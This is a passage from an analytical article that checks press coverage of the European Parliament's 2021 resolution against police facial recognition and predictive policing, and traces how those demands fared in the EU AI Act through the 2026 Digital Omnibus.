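According to Rogal, the EPP issued no press statement, perhaps because Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, had taken a position closer to the EPP's than to Vitanov's. This guess rests partly on a mistake. Rogal describes Johansson as leading the Commission's work on AI legislation, but Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton had presented the AI Act in April. A simpler explanation is that the EPP had lost all three of its amendments and had little to gain from publicising those defeats.

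### Whether it was the first such call

Vitanov said that Parliament had never before called for a moratorium on police facial recognition, a claim that MaltaToday quotes and repeats below its headline. Breyer made a different claim, that Parliament had never before supported a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

The closest precedent is the January 2021 resolution on civil and military AI, in which Parliament asked the Commission only to assess a moratorium. Parliament did not call for one, so the resolution does not contradict Vitanov's claim. The idea was not new to Parliament in October, though, because the report had included a moratorium since Ciuhodaru's first draft.

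Breyer's claim also holds when the January resolution is taken into account, but he made it a few hours early. When he published his press release, members had voted against removing the call for a ban but had not yet adopted the text that contained it. Amendment 3 had been defeated by 144 votes, so there was little doubt that they would adopt the text that evening.

### Bans, moratoriums and headlines

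Most errors in the press coverage come from treating three separate demands as one: the moratorium on police facial recognition, the ban on biometric mass surveillance, and the permanent ban on recognising people by gait, voice and similar traits.

Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) has the most misleading headline. The permanent prohibition does not cover faces, which fall under a separate ban limited to law enforcement processing that leads to mass surveillance. The article itself refers to a permanent ban on the "automated recognition of individuals in public spaces", which it attributes to a statement. MaltaToday uses nearly the same words, so both probably took them from Parliament's press release. Recognising individuals would normally include recognising their faces, so the headline is an understandable inference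 from a loose summary.

The headline better describes what the EU's data protection authorities had asked for earlier in the year. Patrick Breyer quoted them as wanting a "general ban on any use of AI" to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces. Parliament used similar language only for features other than the face. Breyer cited the authorities in support of the vote without mentioning that they had gone further than Parliament.

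MaltaToday reported both the moratorium and the permanent ban without explaining how they fit together. If Parliament had wanted to permanently ban all automated recognition in public, suspending police facial recognition until the technology met certain standards would have mattered only for uses outside public places, such as searching a database for a face in a seized photograph.

EUobserver wrote of a facial recognition "ban for police" in its headline, but used "moratorium" and then "ban" in the first sentence of the article. The law blog Inside Privacy also wrote in its headline that Parliament had voted in favour of "banning" the use of facial recognition. Readers of either headline would not expect that the police could resume using the technology once it met Parliament's conditions. The word is still defensible for mass surveillance, and a moratorium does forbid something while it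 lasts.

Rogal was more careful, describing a ban on police facial recognition "at least in the form of mass surveillance in public spaces". This matches paragraph 31, but he did not mention the moratorium. He also wrote that Parliament called for a ban on predictive policing based on behavioural data, when Parliament said that it "opposes" such use. The difference is small because the resolution is not binding, though a call for a ban would have asked for legislation more directly.

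Rogal describes iBorderCtrl less accurately. It was an EU-funded lie detector, but he presents it as an example of using biometric data to identify people remotely. He says Parliament wanted to end this use, when it wanted to end funding for biometric projects likely to result in mass surveillance.

Computer Weekly avoided these problems. It reported that Parliament opposed using AI to predict crime and called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, and noted that the text was not legally binding. Vitanov's statement, as quoted by MaltaToday, was similarly exact. He distinguished the moratorium from his opposition to predictive policing and to processing that leads to mass surveillance, and did not call the moratorium a ban.

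MaltaToday was unusual in leading with the losing side. Its headline, that the EPP had refused the call for a ban, is broadly fair, since the group had tried to remove both the moratorium and the unconditional ban on mass surveillance. The opening sentence, which says the EPP refused to support a resolution calling for "strong safeguards", is less fair, because the EPP had itself proposed safeguards, such as prior approval by a judge, as an alternative to a ban. The article belongs to a series partly funded by the European Parliament and carries a notice that it reflects only the author's view. The story was also of local interest because Malta had at one point considered facial recognition cameras for crime hotspots such as Paceville.

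Accounts of public opinion also differed. EUobserver wrote in a photo caption that 55% of Europeans opposed facial recognition in public spaces. Breyer cited a YouGov survey of ten EU countries in which a majority opposed biometric mass surveillance. If both meant the same survey, EUobserver broadened the result from ten countries to Europe and from mass surveillance to facial recognition in general, much as the headlines broadened the resolution.

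Reports differ on whether Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, called predictive profiling and similar systems weapons of "math" or "mass" destruction in her speech. Rogal has "math", which is probably what she meant, since *Weapons of Math Destruction* is the title of a 2016 book about harmful algorithms by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

Most of the press overstated what Parliament had done, but Biometric Update understated it. It stressed that members had only refused to delete a call for a ban, not voted for one. This was correct for the vote on amendment 3, and a useful correction for anyone who thought that Parliament had changed the law. But members then adopted the whole text, including the call, so the headline's phrase "keep option" was too weak. Biometric Update also wrote that Parliament had not made the debate public, although it took place in open plenary. It wrote that the EU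 was close to a vote on the AI Act, but, as Rogal reported, Brando Benifei was still drafting Parliament's report on the law.

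## What became of the call for a ban, 2021 to 2026

The Commission replied formally to Vitanov's resolution in a document that Parltrack lists as SP(2021)791. It did not propose the ban that Parliament wanted. In other letters it defended the rule it had proposed in April 2021, which prohibited live identification by the police, with exceptions.

On 5 February 2022 the European Commission (2022) wrote to the Dutch Senate, which had sent it an opinion on the AI Act. Later that month the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom complained in *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need* (2022) that the Commission still wanted to ban only live identification by the police. The organisation pointed out that the police can follow people through public places just as easily by searching recordings afterwards. Parliament's moratorium on facial recognition would have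 covered those searches.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told MEPs that the exceptions were few and narrowly defined. Patrick Breyer answered that the police are looking for thousands of suspects in serious crimes at any time, so the exceptions would justify scanning faces permanently and everywhere. His objection is strong against a rule that only lists permitted purposes. It is weaker against the final law, which requires each authorisation to cover particular people and have an end date, though the police can ask for another when the first runs out.

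### The EPP tries again in 2023

LIBE and the internal market committee jointly prepared Parliament's position on the AI Act, with Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache as co-rapporteurs. The committees supported banning predictive policing of individuals but not of areas and locations, according to Fair Trials, which had campaigned for the ban.

On 11 May 2023 the committees rejected EPP amendments on facial recognition, but the EPP obtained a compromise that would let police search recorded footage with a court's authorisation. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*, the group then surprised the rest of Parliament by tabling new amendments on live identification a week before the plenary vote. The four main groups had agreed not to table alternative amendments, according to Verdict, and Benifei accused the EPP of breaking the agreement.

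Jeroen Lenaers, who had spoken for the EPP in the 2021 debate, coordinated the new amendments. They would have allowed live identification, with a judge's approval, to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes. Lenaers called the Commission's original proposal "very balanced" and presented the amendments as a return to it. His French colleague Geoffroy Didier said the other groups were putting ideology before safety.

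Vitanov also spoke in the debate on 13 June, warning that "those who want to hide will succeed and innocent people will pay the price". In 2021 he had argued mainly that cameras would take away people's anonymity, but here he argued that they would not work. This argument applies to a terrorist who covers their face, but not to a missing child, who usually has no reason to hide from a camera.

The next day, Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions by 335 votes to 235, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso's *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (2023). It also rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP recital stating that the benefits of live identification could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances.

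The vote on missing people was much closer. The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023) reports that members voted 300 to 268 against allowing live searches for them. If 17 opponents had changed sides, the exception would have passed. At least 33 members who supported it did not vote for the EPP's wider set of exceptions, so the purpose of a search mattered to some of them. Excluding abstentions, the exception for missing people won 47% of the vote and the wider set won 41%, barely more than the 39% for Amendment 3 in 2021.

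Parliament then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* gives these figures as the vote for a full ban on live biometric surveillance, but the vote was on the entire law. Benifei said a very large majority of the EPP had supported the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. In 2021, after its amendments failed, the group had voted almost as a block against the resolution.

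In 2023, Parliament went further than its 2021 resolution by seeking to prohibit live identification in public places by anyone, not only the police. But it made an exception for identification from recordings, which the police could use to prosecute serious crimes if a judge agreed (Pingen 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). The moratorium it called for in 2021 would have suspended such searches, so Parliament had given up part of its earlier position before it began negotiating with the governments.

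### The compromise with the governments

The member states' governments and the Commission wanted to keep exceptions for live identification. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, told the BBC after the June vote that the technology should be available only in specific cases, such as terrorism or missing children.

During the negotiations, Parliament considered accepting limited live identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Negotiators reached a deal in early December 2023 that allowed live identification under certain conditions.

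Svenja Hahn, the German liberal who had criticised the EPP in the 2021 debate, complained that the text had changed after the deal. She says in Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* that the police would be able to search recordings without a court's approval. She was partly right about the final law. The police normally need authorisation for such a search, but they can ask for it up to 48 hours afterwards, and it can come from an administrative authority instead of a court. They need no authorisation when they first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to an offence, which covers one of the most common uses of the technology, identifying a person in security footage of a crime.

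Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as recorded in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law entered into force that August.

### What the final law allows

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits the police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. *Recital 33* of the Act describes them as "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined". The police may use it, where strictly necessary, for:

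- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects in 16 kinds of crime, among them murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The last exception is narrower than the one the Commission had proposed, which covered 32 kinds of crime and set the threshold at three years.

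A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Each use must have limits on duration, area and the people sought. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, and they may not base a decision that harms someone on the system's output alone.

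These limits restrict whom the police can look for but not whose faces they scan, so they do not meet the objection that the 25 MEPs raised in 2021.

The Act prohibits predictive policing systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits. The recitals give examples of characteristics that are not enough alone, such as nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt. A system that marked out the children of Vitanov's single mother because of where they live would therefore be illegal. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone whom objective facts already connect to a crime. Because of the word "solely", a police force could also add a little other information to a profile and argue that the prohibition no longer applies.

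The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. This is how Clearview AI built its database. Parliament had wanted to stop police from using private databases, but the Act targets the collection of pictures. Its wording does not clearly prevent police from searching a database that someone else has already built.

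### The law beside the resolution and the amendments

| Subject | Resolution of 2021 | Defeated EPP amendment | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban on police biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance, without exceptions | Amendment 3: allowed where strictly necessary for very specific objectives, with prior judicial authorisation and limits of place and time | Banned for police, with three exceptions that require authorisation and limits of place, time and persons |
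| Identification from recordings | Moratorium, except to identify victims | Amendment 2: no moratorium; better standards and oversight | Allowed, usually with authorisation |
| Predicting who will offend | Opposed | Amendment 1: allowed with "the utmost caution" and safeguards against bias | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Gait, voice and similar features | Permanent ban on automated recognition in public | None | Same rules as for faces |
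| Private face databases | Ban on police use | None | Ban on building them by indiscriminate collection |
| AI in court decisions | Ban on proposing decisions | None | Allowed as a high-risk use, with safeguards |
| Scoring of individuals | Ban on mass-scale scoring | None | Ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
| EU research funding | End funding likely to result in mass surveillance | Amendment 3: end it only where the surveillance breaks the law | Not covered |

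The Act's rule on live identification is much closer to Amendment 3 than to paragraph 31 of the resolution. It is worded as a ban, but it permits the practice under nearly the same conditions as the amendment, including strict necessity, specific purposes, authorisation, and limits on place and time. It is looser than Amendment 3 in allowing administrative authorities to give authorisation and in accepting late approval in emergencies, but stricter in setting a closed list of purposes and crimes.

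The law's likeness to the EPP's defeated amendment is more likely to come from the Commission's proposal than from the amendment itself. The Commission had proposed a ban with similar exceptions almost six months before the 2021 vote, and the EPP openly supported that proposal in 2023.

Amendment 2 is also closer to the outcome than the moratorium is, because the police may use identification systems while standards improve. On prediction, the Act falls between Parliament's position and Amendment 1. Parliament opposed all police systems that pick out likely offenders, and the Act prohibits only some. Amendment 1 would have accepted even a score based entirely on a profile, provided the police had removed the bias, but the Act forbids such a score however accurate or unbiased it is.

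The resolution had more success with demands that the EPP did not try to change. As Parliament had asked, police forces and other public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. They must also register these systems. Parliament had wanted audit results in public registers, but entries for policing go into a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see.

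The law restricts gait analysis far less than the resolution would have. In March 2023 the French parliament backed camera software for the Paris Olympics that would flag abandoned packages and dangerous crowding. According to The Irish Times, supporters said the software would not scan faces, but it would detect gait and gestures. The permanent prohibition that the European Parliament called for would have covered the analysis as well as the recognition of such features. The Act's rule on live identification does not apply to software that analyses how people move without trying to identify them.

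### The rules in force

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on them that month. Under them, software that forecasts where crime will occur is in principle outside the ban, as long as it does not profile individuals. Paragraph 24 of the resolution had left this distinction between forecasting locations and profiling individuals unclear.

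The exceptions for live identification apply only in member states that pass a law permitting it, and that law may set stricter conditions. In a state without such a law, the police may not use live identification even to find a kidnapped child, so the situation there is close to what Parliament wanted in 2021. Ireland and Denmark are largely exempt from these rules because of their opt-outs from EU cooperation on policing.

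Italy's cabinet has approved the country's first decree on police use of AI, according to Italy News. The decree requires human oversight and limits surveillance. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, described AI as "a support tool, not an automated policeman". Vitanov's resolution contained the same principle, which the EPP had not disputed.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, with Budapest Pride the obvious target. The EU's AI Act lets police use live facial recognition to identify suspects for only 16 kinds of crime. Attending a banned march is not one of them, so scanning the marchers live to identify them for that offence would be illegal. The Act also treats identification after a short delay as live, so that police cannot evade the rule by waiting a few minutes. But if officers photograph the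 march and search for the faces days later, the weaker rules on recordings apply.

Those rules will now take effect later than planned. On 16 June 2026 Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The main changes described in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* are a new ban on apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent and a delay to the obligations for high-risk systems. Neither alters the prohibition on live identification, but the delay covers the duty to obtain authorisation for searching recordings, which was due to apply from August 2026. The new date for such systems is 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, police searches of recorded footage remain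 subject to national law and to EU data protection rules, which allow the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.
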